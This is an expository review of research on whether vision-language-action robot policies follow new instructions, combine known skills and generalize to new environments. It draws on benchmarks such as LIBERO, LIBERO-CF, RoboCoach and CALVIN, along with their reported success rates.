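Outsiders often cannot check whether a model's tuning included the tasks used to test it. Wang and colleagues compared their model with InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, but could not tell whether InstructGPT had been trained on their test tasks because the data were not public. The same problem applies to any current model whose training data are private.

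Writing new tests after a model's training has ended solves part of the problem, because the model cannot have memorized the answers. Pyatkin and colleagues did something close to this by pairing new constraints with unpublished requests, and the program that accompanies *LIFT* can generate more tests. But new prompts do not make counting words or copying a passage a new kind of task, because training data drawn from much of the public web probably includes many examples of both.

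## Do language-commanded robots follow the command or repeat what the scene suggests?

Researchers can identify what is new to a robot more easily than what is new to a language model. Many robot models have broad earlier training, but researchers can list every scene and instruction in the demonstrations used to prepare the robot for a particular test. In LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for VLAs, the test contains almost nothing that wasn't in those demonstrations.

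*LIBERO* (2023) introduced the benchmark to study how a robot carries over what it knows as it learns one task after another. Developers of VLAs now mostly fine-tune a model on demonstrations of the tasks and test it on the same tasks. The four standard suites have ten tasks each, all for a simulated arm. In the Spatial suite, the arm picks up a black bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. In the Object suite, it puts a grocery item in a basket. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, and the Long tasks have two steps.

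Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test keeps the instruction, objects, background and success criterion of a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A policy would therefore score highly whether it replayed the behavior it learned for the scene, retrieved the behavior it learned for the command, or pursued the goal.

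### Moving the objects and changing the request

Zhou and colleagues changed the tests in ways that require different actions, and some models that had scored above 90% fell to 0%. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm grasped the soup when told to "pick up the salad dressing". When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on the empty spot. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was gibberish such as "fdsgfdsgsd". They give no counts for these examples, but they also measured how far they could move a target before the models failed. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

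The benchmark's original scores for changed requests are unreliable. Chen and colleagues, who described the idealized form of command retrieval, point out that the released code gave the robot the old instruction while scoring it on the new task. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. With the correct instructions, π0.5 had these success rates:

| Suite | Original test | Reworded instruction | Objects swapped | New request |
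|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

The correction rules out a total collapse, but success still falls by at least 45 points whenever the arm has to do something different. The new requests are feasible, since a simple program given every object's position completed 90 of 100 trials in the Object suite. The follow-up benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds disturbances while the robot is working and again finds large weaknesses in policies that score well on standard tests.

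*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, varying seven features of the tests one at a time. Success fell most when the camera's viewpoint or the arm's initial pose changed. π0's success rate dropped from 94.2% to 15.8% with a changed viewpoint and to 6.6% with a changed initial pose. This is a serious practical weakness, but it is little evidence about whether the arm follows commands, because even a policy that pursues a goal can fail if it misjudges where its arm is.

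Rewritten instructions did less harm, lowering success by 25 points on average. To check whether the models followed the new wording or ignored it, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, did about as well as before on the Object suite. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Success also collapsed when the researchers blacked out the cameras, so the arm was not just repeating a fixed motion.

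### The new instruction or the familiar task

LIBERO-CF, the benchmark that Fang and colleagues built in 2026, measures how often a robot disregards a new instruction and does the scene's familiar task. It gives the arm 50 new but feasible tasks in LIBERO's scenes, such as picking up an object that was only part of the background in training, or one that never appeared there. The researchers ran each task 50 times:

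| Model | Touches the requested object | Completes the requested task | Touches the familiar task's object | Completes the familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four models completed the familiar task far more often than the requested one. Clumsiness also contributed to the failures, because π0.5 completed the requested task less than half as often as it touched the requested object. But clumsiness cannot explain why π0.5 completed the familiar task in 61% of trials.

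Fang and colleagues then removed the familiar task's object from the 15 scenes in one suite and gave the same new instructions. Average success for OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 20% to 40%. A less cluttered table may account for some of this gain. But the models also touched the requested object in 64% of trials, up from 39%, which suggests that the familiar object had been drawing the arm away.

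The scene can change what a robot does even when the instruction stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues reran this suite in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, five tasks shared the instruction to put the cookie box on the plate. The share of trials in which π0.5 first closed its gripper on the box ranged from 4% to 100%, depending on the scene. π0.5 could therefore connect the words with the box to some extent, but in some scenes the surroundings influenced it more than the instruction did. In five other scenes the instruction named a ramekin (a small dish), and π0.5 almost never went for it, so it may not have connected that word with the object.

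Fang and colleagues found the same behavior on a real arm. They placed three identical cups in a row and fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one demonstration for each of the other two. When told to pick up the left cup, the arm picked up the middle one in eight of ten trials. In another setup, the training task was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to move only the apple, the arm frequently moved the banana too.

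### When the scene leaves the task open

There is a good reply to these results on behalf of the robots. Where each scene came with only one task, the tests blame the policy for lacking a skill that its training never required. If this is right, language should matter more where one scene serves many tasks, and LIBERO-Goal provides that comparison. Fang and colleagues tested the models with and without their instructions:

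| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT with instruction | OpenVLA-OFT without | π0.5 with instruction | π0.5 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% | 98.0% | 10.2% |
| Long | 94.5% | 85.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |

An arm that always did the same one of the ten tasks in the Goal suite would score 10%, and both models score almost exactly that without an instruction. With an instruction, they choose the correct task nearly every time, so the command governs their behavior in this suite. Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions seriously hurt OpenVLA-OFT only in the Long suite. That finding is hard to reconcile with this table or with the design of Goal, where nothing in the scene indicates which task the user wants.

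The high Goal scores support the reply, but they don't show that the policy pursues a goal. The test uses commands from training, so a policy that only retrieved the behavior it had learned for each command would score just as well. Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 altered commands and scenes in 120 trials based on the Goal suite. It did what the change required, or nearly did, in 15 trials. It did the original task in 55 and another task from its demonstrations in 44. The altered words often changed what the arm did, but usually to another task it had practiced.

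In a further experiment, Fang and colleagues tested the reply more directly by giving the real arm 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and zero, one or two of each neglected task. Across four neglected tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 trials, respectively. Two demonstrations are very few for learning a movement from nothing, so π0.5 probably already had most of the necessary skills and had to learn that the instruction could change the task.

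Developers had also fine-tuned the tested models on LIBERO's few dozen tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about a broadly trained model such as π0.7. Fang and colleagues answer that users will do the same, fine-tuning a model on a few tasks and expecting its earlier training to cover the rest. If so, the failures are a fair warning about using VLAs this way, though they don't show what the models could do before fine-tuning.

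### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

If the scene alone already pulls the arm towards a familiar task, one can estimate that pull and correct for it. Fang and colleagues call their method *counterfactual action guidance*. At each step, it computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, and combines them:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

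Suppose the arm would move 10 cm left without an instruction and 2 cm left when asked for an object on the right. The instruction shifts the movement by 8 cm, not enough to change its direction. With $w = 1.5$, the shift becomes 12 cm and the arm moves 2 cm right. The formula has the same form as classifier-free guidance in diffusion planners, but it works on finished movements instead of predicted noise.

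The movement without an instruction can come from the same model with its instruction removed, which requires no extra training, or from a second model trained without language. On LIBERO-CF, the first version raised π0.5's success on the requested tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the second raised it to 21.7% while reducing completions of the familiar task from 60.9% to 36.2%. On the four neglected tasks with the real arm, guidance raised successes out of 40 from 3 to 8, from 8 to 20, and from 22 to 30, so guidance and extra demonstrations worked well together.

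The method cannot add a skill that the model lacks. OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly responded to instructions before, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Too large a value of $w$ makes movements inaccurate, and computing two movements takes about 1.6 times as long as computing one. Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 with the instruction randomly left out, which is the usual way to prepare an image generator for guidance, but its success on the Spatial part of LIBERO-CF fell from 24.4% to 3.7%.

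Guidance may also harm performance on familiar tasks. Fang and colleagues found no loss in their real-world tests, but when Zhang and colleagues ran the training-free version on the original LIBERO tasks, π0.5's success fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. Guidance also did not help when objects had moved. Their explanation is that the instruction itself can lead the arm to the wrong place.

### When the instruction overrides what the robot sees

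Zhang and colleagues put six models through the test with the soup and the milk described earlier. They chose five scenes in which scene replay, command retrieval and pursuit each predict a reach to a different place, and recorded where the gripper first closed:

| Model | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old place | Requested object itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
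| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

The first three models show a *scene shortcut*, which is another term for scene replay. The π models mostly show an *instruction shortcut*, or command retrieval. When the command includes the word "milk", the arm goes to where the milk used to be. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) had already described VLAs that associate an object's name with its place in the demonstrations.

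This makes LIBERO-CF results harder to interpret. The Object suite puts its targets in only two places, so the scene's usual target often stands where the requested object stood when it was a target in training. If the arm went to that place because of the instruction, it would touch the usual target, and the benchmark would count this as a return to the familiar task. Some of π0.5's apparent scene replay in that suite may therefore be a response to the command, with the policy going to the place it learned for the requested object. If the requested object was never a target in training, the policy has no such place to return to, and the scene is the more likely cause.

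π0.5 also has some ability to find an object that has moved. It is a transformer, a type of network in which each part of the input draws information from other parts. The strength of this connection is called attention. When the researchers moved an object, the attention from its name to its new position was on average 6.4 times the average for the whole image. In π0, the attention did not follow the object. π0 had already lost this ability before anyone fine-tuned it on LIBERO, so the narrow final training can't be the only cause of such failures.

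The instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. It can first affect how the network processes the image, which then affects the movement, or it can affect the movement directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time in 200 trials with moved objects. The table uses their stricter count, which leaves out grasps that a learned trajectory could explain:

| Blocked route | Grasps of the moved object | Completed tasks |
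|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 81 |

Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct grasps, while blocking the route through the image eliminated them. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 still grasped the right object in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route. A test with that usual layout could not have revealed the conflict, because both routes lead the robot to the same place. The two routes are not fully separate, since the network also mixes image information into its representation of the instruction. Even so, this is good evidence that the policy has both a tendency to go to the object it sees and a stronger tendency to go to the place it learned.

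The researchers used this finding to design a more selective form of guidance. π0.5 turns random noise into a movement over several steps, and their method changes each step $v$ to

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d,$$

where $v_g$ is the contribution of the route through the image and $v_d$ that of the direct route. They set $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, which strengthens the first and cancels the second. In the Object suite with moved objects, π0.5's success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The model's parameters did not change, so it must already have had the skills for these extra successes.

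The method did not help with barbecue sauce, whose name did not reliably direct the network's attention to the bottle. When a target in the Goal suite was more than 30 cm from its usual place, success rose only from 6% to 13%. All the tests were in simulation.

If an instruction mainly selects a stored behavior, we would also expect models to struggle with instructions about how to carry out a task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested this by giving models corrections, both on recorded situations and while the robot was working. The models consistently struggled to follow them, even those designed to follow instructions better. A robot may therefore do the task the user names but ignore how the user wants it done.

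### Changing what the training rewards

Several methods from 2026 try to prevent the shortcuts during training, rather than use guidance to repair the policy afterwards. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *APT* that a demonstration may contain hundreds of images and actions but only one instruction. The *action expert*, the part of a VLA that produces movements, usually starts with random parameters. It can quickly learn to predict actions from images alone, and its early errors may damage the language abilities of the model it is attached to.

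Their method, *action expert pretraining*, has two stages. The action expert first learns from images and actions without instructions, while the vision-language model stays fixed. The researchers then add layers that receive the instruction and train the whole system. This order is meant to counter the scene shortcut by letting the action expert learn how to move before it learns how instructions should change its movements.

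A simulated pick-and-place test supports this. It randomizes the positions of objects, so memorized positions are of little use. Xu and colleagues trained the same design with and without the first stage:

| Test | Without action pretraining | With action pretraining | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 88% | 98% | 84% |
| New objects | 56% | 84% | 70% |
| New containers | 66% | 92% | 86% |
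| New objects and surroundings | 34% | 58% | 50% |

The first two columns are the most informative because they share the same design. The method's advantage over π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO is less certain. Xu and colleagues list π0.5 at 0% or 1% for new requests, but Chen and colleagues measured 11% to 53% with the corrected code, so the lower figures may come from the faulty code. Zhang and colleagues retested a released APT model that kept its vision-language model fixed. It succeeded in 30.9% of trials with new requests, compared with 29.6% for π0.5, but in only 18.8% of trials with moved objects, compared with 31.7% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues got better results when they also trained the vision-language model, but the retest did not cover that version.

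Chen and colleagues instead change the data through *equivariant counterfactual training*, which adds demonstrations where the same instruction requires a different movement because the scene is different. In simulation, they mirror a scene and the arm's path, replay the path, and keep the new demonstration if the replay succeeds. They then train on the original and its counterpart together. For π0.5, this raised average success from 36% to 59% with swapped objects and from 21% to 28% with new requests.

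The experiment with a real arm compared models trained on 400 demonstrations each. The model trained with the objects in a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with the target in a new position. Spreading the demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30, and using matched pairs from those layouts raised it to 35. Since the number of demonstrations stayed the same, the improvement must come from examples in which the instruction alone was not enough to determine the correct movement.

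The scenes also have to look different enough for the robot to tell which movement is right. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, the correct movement changed, but the main objects stayed in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

The method also teaches only the distinctions that the new examples contain. When the researchers asked π0.5 to put the bowl in a new place in the Spatial suite, it put the bowl in the old place in 29 of 30 trials before the extra training and in 3 of 30 afterwards. But when they asked for a different object, the arm still picked up the bowl, which every training instruction in that suite had named.

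## Can robots perform tasks that combine known skills in new ways?

Even a robot that follows instructions reliably may receive one that combines familiar parts in a new way. Sometimes the *sequence* is new. A robot that has learned to set a table and to make tea may have to do both in a row, starting the tea from the state in which it finished setting the table. In other cases the *pairing* of skill, object and place is new. A robot that has put yellow cubes on yellow plates and green cubes on green plates may have to put a yellow cube on a green plate.

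If errors in separate skills are independent, their success rates multiply, as with picking up and placing the milk. Three skills that each succeed 90% of the time should succeed in sequence about 73% of the time, and only a lower rate suggests that the robot has trouble combining them. For a new pairing, the fair comparison is a familiar task with the same steps. Both baselines are approximate because one skill can make the next harder, for instance by leaving a cup too close to the edge of a plate.

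### What π0.7 learns from

The broadest evidence comes from π0.7, the VLA that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Its training prompts include pictures of the scene a few moments ahead, which Ai and colleagues call *subgoal images*, and *subtask text*, which names the next step, such as "pick up the peeler" when the whole task is to peel vegetables. The prompts also include *episode labels*, which give the recording's quality score, its length and whether the robot made a mistake.

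The labels let the model learn from clumsy and failed attempts without treating them as good examples. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies the highest quality, no mistakes, and a length shorter than that of about 85% of the recordings of that task. This resembles commanding a high return that appears in the data. Training randomly omits parts of the prompt, so the robot can work with whichever parts are available.

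A separate 14-billion-parameter image generator draws the subgoal images while the robot works. It was trained on web images and videos as well as robot data, so it may be able to depict the result of an unfamiliar instruction. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although Physical Intelligence had only collected data of moving food the other way. π0.7 needed the generated images to succeed. In another test, the robot had to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, and π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. Both tests use counterfactual instructions, so a robot that only replayed the behavior it had learned for each scene would fail.

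Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% for seen tasks, and between 60% and 80% for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. Failures in individual steps could explain this drop, even if the robots have no trouble combining skills. For example, if each step of a three-step task succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task would succeed about 73% of the time. We would need the success rate of each step on its own to know whether combining skills causes additional failures.

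### The air fryer and the coach

Physical Intelligence collected no demonstrations of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. When π0.7 was given only a command to do this, it completed part of the task after a few false starts, according to Ai and colleagues' announcement. It did much better when a person coached it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

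The coach told the robot which steps to take, in what order and when to move on. The robot still had to find the right part of the appliance and produce the movements, and it did even better with generated subgoal images. The older models π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with coaching, so coaching alone was not enough. The result is therefore good evidence that π0.7 can carry out steps on an appliance it has hardly encountered, but weak evidence that it can work out a new sequence.

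Ai and colleagues then trained a second model on the coach's instructions to generate the next instruction based on the scene. Across five tasks, π0.7 did about as well with this model as with a live coach, and nobody had to steer the arms to record new demonstrations. However, the system as a whole had by then learned the sequence from a person.

It is also unclear how new the task was. After a long search, Ai and colleagues found two recordings in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with related material in DROID, a public collection of robot data. They say these look quite different from what the robot did in the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the arm in the DROID clip opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The robot and object are different, so the movements may well differ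 too, but the clip contains most of the steps in the task.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are truly "seen" or "unseen" because their dataset is so large and varied. A related skill may appear under another label or as an incidental part of another task.

### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Another test paired a familiar task with a robot that had never performed it. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry-folding data on small, light two-armed robots and none on its pair of heavy industrial UR5e arms. Given generated subgoal images, π0.7 folded a T-shirt with the UR5e arms in 80% of trials.

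For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators controlled the same arms remotely. They had folded shirts with the smaller robots but never with these arms. Each made three attempts, and their overall success rate was 80.6%. With about 30 attempts, chance could easily move that rate by 14 percentage points in either direction, so the comparison shows only that the model and the operators had success rates in the same range.

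When operators recorded folding on the small robots, they often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead grasped the cloth vertically, which suits the larger arms better. The model may have learned vertical grasps from other tasks on the UR5e. If so, it combined a folding skill learned from the small robots with a grasp learned on the UR5e.

### Which data the results depend on

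Ai and colleagues ran two controlled experiments on the training data. In the first, they trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the recordings, with and without episode labels. As they added worse recordings, performance kept improving with labels but could decline without them. This supports using quality labels, but laundry folding was a familiar task, so the experiment does not test whether robots can combine known skills in new ways.

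The second experiment tested short unseen tasks, such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan. Removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance substantially, while a model trained without a random 20% did much better. Both models had the same amount of data, so variety must matter. Varied data may teach the model to combine skills more freely, or the most varied fifth may contain most of the rare recordings that resemble the test tasks, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

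### Four new routes

Tests with a known list of training tasks avoid this uncertainty. *RoboCoach* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that performs long tasks one step at a time. A router program names the next step, and a version of the policy specialized in that type of skill, such as pressing or placing, carries it out. A judge uses camera images to decide when the step is complete. A learned simulator finds the steps where the system tends to get stuck, and people record demonstrations of those steps to improve it. With 150 new demonstrations per robot, success on familiar tasks rose from 13.3% to 75.0% on one real robot and from 40.0% to 83.8% on another.

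Liu and colleagues then tested four routes that they had excluded from all training. Their results for the familiar tasks let us calculate a baseline for each route:

| New route | Successes in 20 trials | Baseline from familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table, then make tea | 13 | 18 |
| Press a green button, then pull a lamp cord | 3 | At least 12 |
| Place two shoes in reverse order, then close the box | 5 | 12 |
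| Press two buttons in reverse order | 7 | 14 |

The robot set the table in all 20 familiar trials and made tea in 18, which is the first baseline. The second baseline combines one step from a task that succeeded in 70% of trials with one from a task that succeeded in 85%. Each step must have succeeded at least as often as the task it came from, so the two together should succeed in at least 60%. The last two baselines are the results for the same skills in the usual order.

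The samples are small, but the robots succeeded 28 times where the baselines predict at least 56 successes. Weak individual skills cannot explain this shortfall, since the baselines already account for them. For long tasks in general, Liu and colleagues stress that each skill changes the state in which the next one starts, so a small error can make later skills fail. This would fit the results on the reversed routes, where each skill begins from an unfamiliar state, but confirming it would require counting how many trials failed at each step.

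A comparison model with a single set of adjustments for all skills failed in all 80 trials, despite using the same router and judge. This contrast exaggerates the benefit of separate specialists, because the comparison model was also much worse at the familiar tasks. It made tea successfully in only 4 of 20 trials, and its own baseline is about 14 successes in 80. It also learned from demonstrations spread evenly over the tasks instead of concentrated on the weak steps.

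### Sixteen tasks out of 64

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* which combinations a robot has to see in training. Their simulated arm puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. They trained their policy from scratch, except for a ready-made image encoder, so it could not have learned the held-out tasks earlier.

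The first experiment used only four tasks for training. Object 1 always went with container 1 and button 1, object 2 with container 2 and button 2, and so on. The policy did well on these four tasks but succeeded in only 0.4% of trials on the other 60. It could not learn from this data which part of the instruction governs which step, because any one part was enough to identify the whole task.

The next training set had 16 tasks, chosen so that every pair of object and container, object and button, and container and button occurred exactly once. The policy trained on them succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the 48 held-out tasks. A policy trained on all 64 tasks reached 78.6%, so training on a quarter of the tasks was enough to nearly match it.

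Wang and colleagues support their argument with an upper bound on the difference between test loss and training loss. Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution and $M$ the largest possible loss. An instruction $l$ consists of the part $l_i$ for one step and the remaining parts $l_{-i}$, while $z$ is what the robot observes and $a$ is its action. Then

$$|\Delta| \le M\Big(\|q(l_i)-p(l_i)\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|q(l_{-i}\mid l_i)-p(l_{-i}\mid l_i)\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|q(z,a\mid l)-p(z,a\mid l)\|_1\Big).$$

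The first term is large if individual objects, containers or buttons are missing from training. The second is large if familiar parts appear in new combinations. The third is large if the same instruction leads to different situations or actions.

The bound is valid but too loose to explain the results. Each distance can range from 0 to 2. If the test draws evenly from all 64 tasks, the second term falls only from 1.875 with the four training tasks to 1.5 with the 16, yet success rose from 0.4% to 78.2%. The direct evidence about pairs is more convincing. Among policies trained on the same number of tasks, success on a held-out task generally rose with how many of its pairs had appeared in training.

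To find out whether the first policy lacked skills, Wang and colleagues gave it one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Success on the 60 tasks it had not originally learned rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. They conclude that the first policy already had the skills but lacked *instruction steering*, the ability to select the right skill when the instruction is new. The 54.7% is evidence for this conclusion, but it does not measure success on unseen combinations because the policy had already seen each task once.

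One remedy is to give the policy only the part of the instruction that applies to the current step. In the 64-task test, this worked well even with few training tasks, but it can fail when the right way to do one step depends on another. In one task, the arm had to put two objects into different containers, and the instruction named only the second container. The policy failed because its input for the first step did not include which container to avoid. A policy given the full instruction could learn to avoid that container, provided that training covered every pair of first object and second container.

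### The blue cube goes to the blue plate

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in large pretrained VLAs. They fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of putting a cube on the plate of the same color, using four colors, and then tested the 12 combinations in which the colors differ. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials with matching colors and 8.4% of trials with different ones. Both tasks consist of one pick and one placement, so a model that could combine the skills it had learned should succeed close to 100% of the time on the new pairs. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from failing to combine them.

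Yang and colleagues blame a *vision shortcut*, another name for scene replay. When a real arm was told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate. In training, whenever the gripper held a blue cube, the next step was to put it on the blue plate.

The word "blue" in the instruction could have caused the same mistake, but a further test counts against this explanation. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on separate recordings of each skill and then commanded one skill at a time. π0.5 still succeeded in only 25.7% of trials with new combinations. If the placement command named only the green plate, no word in it could have led the arm to the blue one. This also points to a limit of coaching, because breaking a task into steps does not help much if the scene still determines what the robot does.

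Their remedy is called CRAFT. It creates training examples for new combinations without new recordings:

1. Take an image from a demonstration, such as the arm holding a blue cube, and change the instruction so that the cube belongs on the green plate.
2. Have the model form an internal representation of the skill required now, which is placing on the green plate. No recording shows the right movement for this image.
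3. Find a recording in which the arm does place something on the green plate.
4. Combine the representation from step 2 with the image information from that other recording, and train the model to predict the movement recorded there.

The model also learns when a new instruction should not change the current skill. If the arm is still reaching for the blue cube and the new instruction changes only the plate, the arm should keep reaching. Both kinds of example are necessary. π0.5's success rate on new combinations was 0.4% with only the examples that leave the current skill unchanged, 14.7% with only those that change it, and 84.2% with both.

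The method improved all three models that Yang and colleagues tested. The table gives success rates on new combinations:

| Model | Cube and plate, standard | Cube and plate, CRAFT | With a button as well, standard | With a button as well, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| π0 | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

On a real robot, successes with new combinations rose from 9 to 43 out of 60 trials. When the colors matched, both versions succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The method assumes that the operations always come in the same order and that the data include every skill, so it addresses new pairings but not new sequences.

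Yang and colleagues also changed the instruction while the arm was moving. Specifying a different plate had no effect while the arm was still reaching for the cube, but specifying a different cube made it change direction. It did this from positions it had reached while performing another skill, so it did not need to begin at the start of a recorded movement.

### Correcting where the robot acts

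In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, the diagnosis is that policies go to the wrong object or place but still know how to handle the right one. They split the chance that a step succeeds into two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reaches the right place}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{reaches the right place}).$$

π0.5 succeeded in 94.0% of trials on the original LIBERO tasks and 39.0% on versions with one element changed, such as the object, the destination or the surrounding scene. If we treat each task as a single step and assume that the arm still succeeded 94% of the time once it reached the right place, it must have got there in only about 41% of trials on the changed tasks.

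The ReGuide method does not change the policy's parameters. It uses the policy's next few movements to predict where the arm is heading. If the arm is heading for the wrong object, ReGuide moves the gripper near the right one, to a position chosen to resemble those in the demonstrations, and then returns control to the policy. Success on the changed tasks rose to 94.5% when the simulator supplied the true positions of the objects, and to 87.5% when ReGuide had to find them itself. On a real robot, success on new pairings and unseen objects rose from 15% to 90%.

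Much of this improvement comes from the program, which picks the object, moves the arm most of the way and sometimes helps finish the step. To isolate the policy's contribution, Zhang and colleagues moved the gripper to the requested object and then let π0.5 act alone. It grasped the object in 95.8% of trials, compared with 64.5% without the initial help. In another test, they kept the program but replaced the policy's movements near the object with a fixed routine that lowered and closed the gripper. Success on the changed tasks fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. These results are strong evidence that the policy's local skills still work in new combinations, but they do not show that π0.5 can combine the skills unaided.

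The diagnosis fits other models less well. With the same help, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 reached only about 70%. Each succeeded in 2 of 50 trials with a moka pot, compared with 49 for π0.5, so they had not learned all the necessary local skills.

### Broad tests and clean tests

The three studies of pairings largely agree that the robot has the skill but selects the wrong object or place. Wang and colleagues trace this error to the link between instruction and skill, Yang and colleagues to the image, and Zhang and colleagues to the choice of target. These explanations can all be true of one policy. The problem in RoboCoach is different, because its robots fell well short of the baseline even though the router named every step.

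These studies identify which tasks were new more reliably than the π0.7 tests do, because the researchers know every task in their final training data. They still can't fully guarantee that a task was new, since π0.5 and GR00T had extensive earlier training. Only the policy of Wang and colleagues learned all its robot skills from a known list. The tests also cover only a few objects and kinds of movement, and the near-zero results come from deliberately extreme data in which every object has exactly one destination.

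A large, varied collection such as π0.7's probably contains many objects with several destinations each. The 64-task experiment shows that a modest number of well-chosen pairings can be enough, so the clean failures do not contradict π0.7's broad success. They make it more plausible that π0.7 succeeds because its data is varied, as the experiment with the most varied fifth also suggests. But broad training does not guarantee success after fine-tuning. π0.5 did much worse on MESA's unseen object categories, which may be partly because it failed to recognize the objects.

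The evidence on new sequences is weaker than the evidence on new pairings. In the air fryer task, a human coach or a model trained on the coach's instructions supplied the order of the steps, and in RoboCoach the router supplied it. The real arm trained with temporal representation alignment completed most trials in which one step depended on another without being given the order. But those tasks were much shorter than loading an air fryer, which π0.7 could not finish from a single command.

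## When the environment changes, does the policy still pursue the same goal?

Tests of new pairings and sequences usually keep the robot in familiar surroundings. When someone takes a robot home, the command is familiar, but the drawer looks different and is in a different place. The robot may fail because it can't handle the new drawer, or it may skillfully do something the user didn't ask for.

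### Three rooms for training and a fourth for the test

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) uses four simulated rooms, A to D. In each room, a robot arm stands at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch, a button and three colored blocks. The textures and the positions of the drawer, door, switch and button differ between rooms, but the desk, the robot and the fixed camera are always in the same place.

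In the hardest version of the test, a policy trains in rooms A, B and C and then works in room D. It attempts 1,000 chains of five instructions, which might include opening the drawer and then pushing a block into it. It receives the next instruction only after completing the current one. The tasks appeared in training, but the wording of the instructions is new.

The original baseline trained largely by relabelling. With only the fixed camera, it had these success rates in room D:

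| Training rooms | First instruction | First two | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 48.9% | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| A, B, C and D | 28.2% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| A, B and C | 20.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Most of the drop on the first instruction occurred while room D was still in the training data. The policy therefore had trouble learning from several rooms at once, and the unfamiliar room reduced success further. In a separate test of single tasks, success also depended heavily on the arm's starting position. Mees and colleagues suspect that the policy used this position as a clue to the task, so they start every chain from a neutral position.

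Current models do far better than the original one-camera baseline, which completed an average of about 0.2 instructions per five-instruction chain. *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) lists averages of 3.27 to 4.53 for models trained in rooms A, B and C. LIRA, one of the best models in the list, completes the first instruction in 98.8% of chains and all five in 80.5%. When it has completed four, it completes the fifth about 94% of the time, so it copes fairly well with the changes its earlier actions made to the room.

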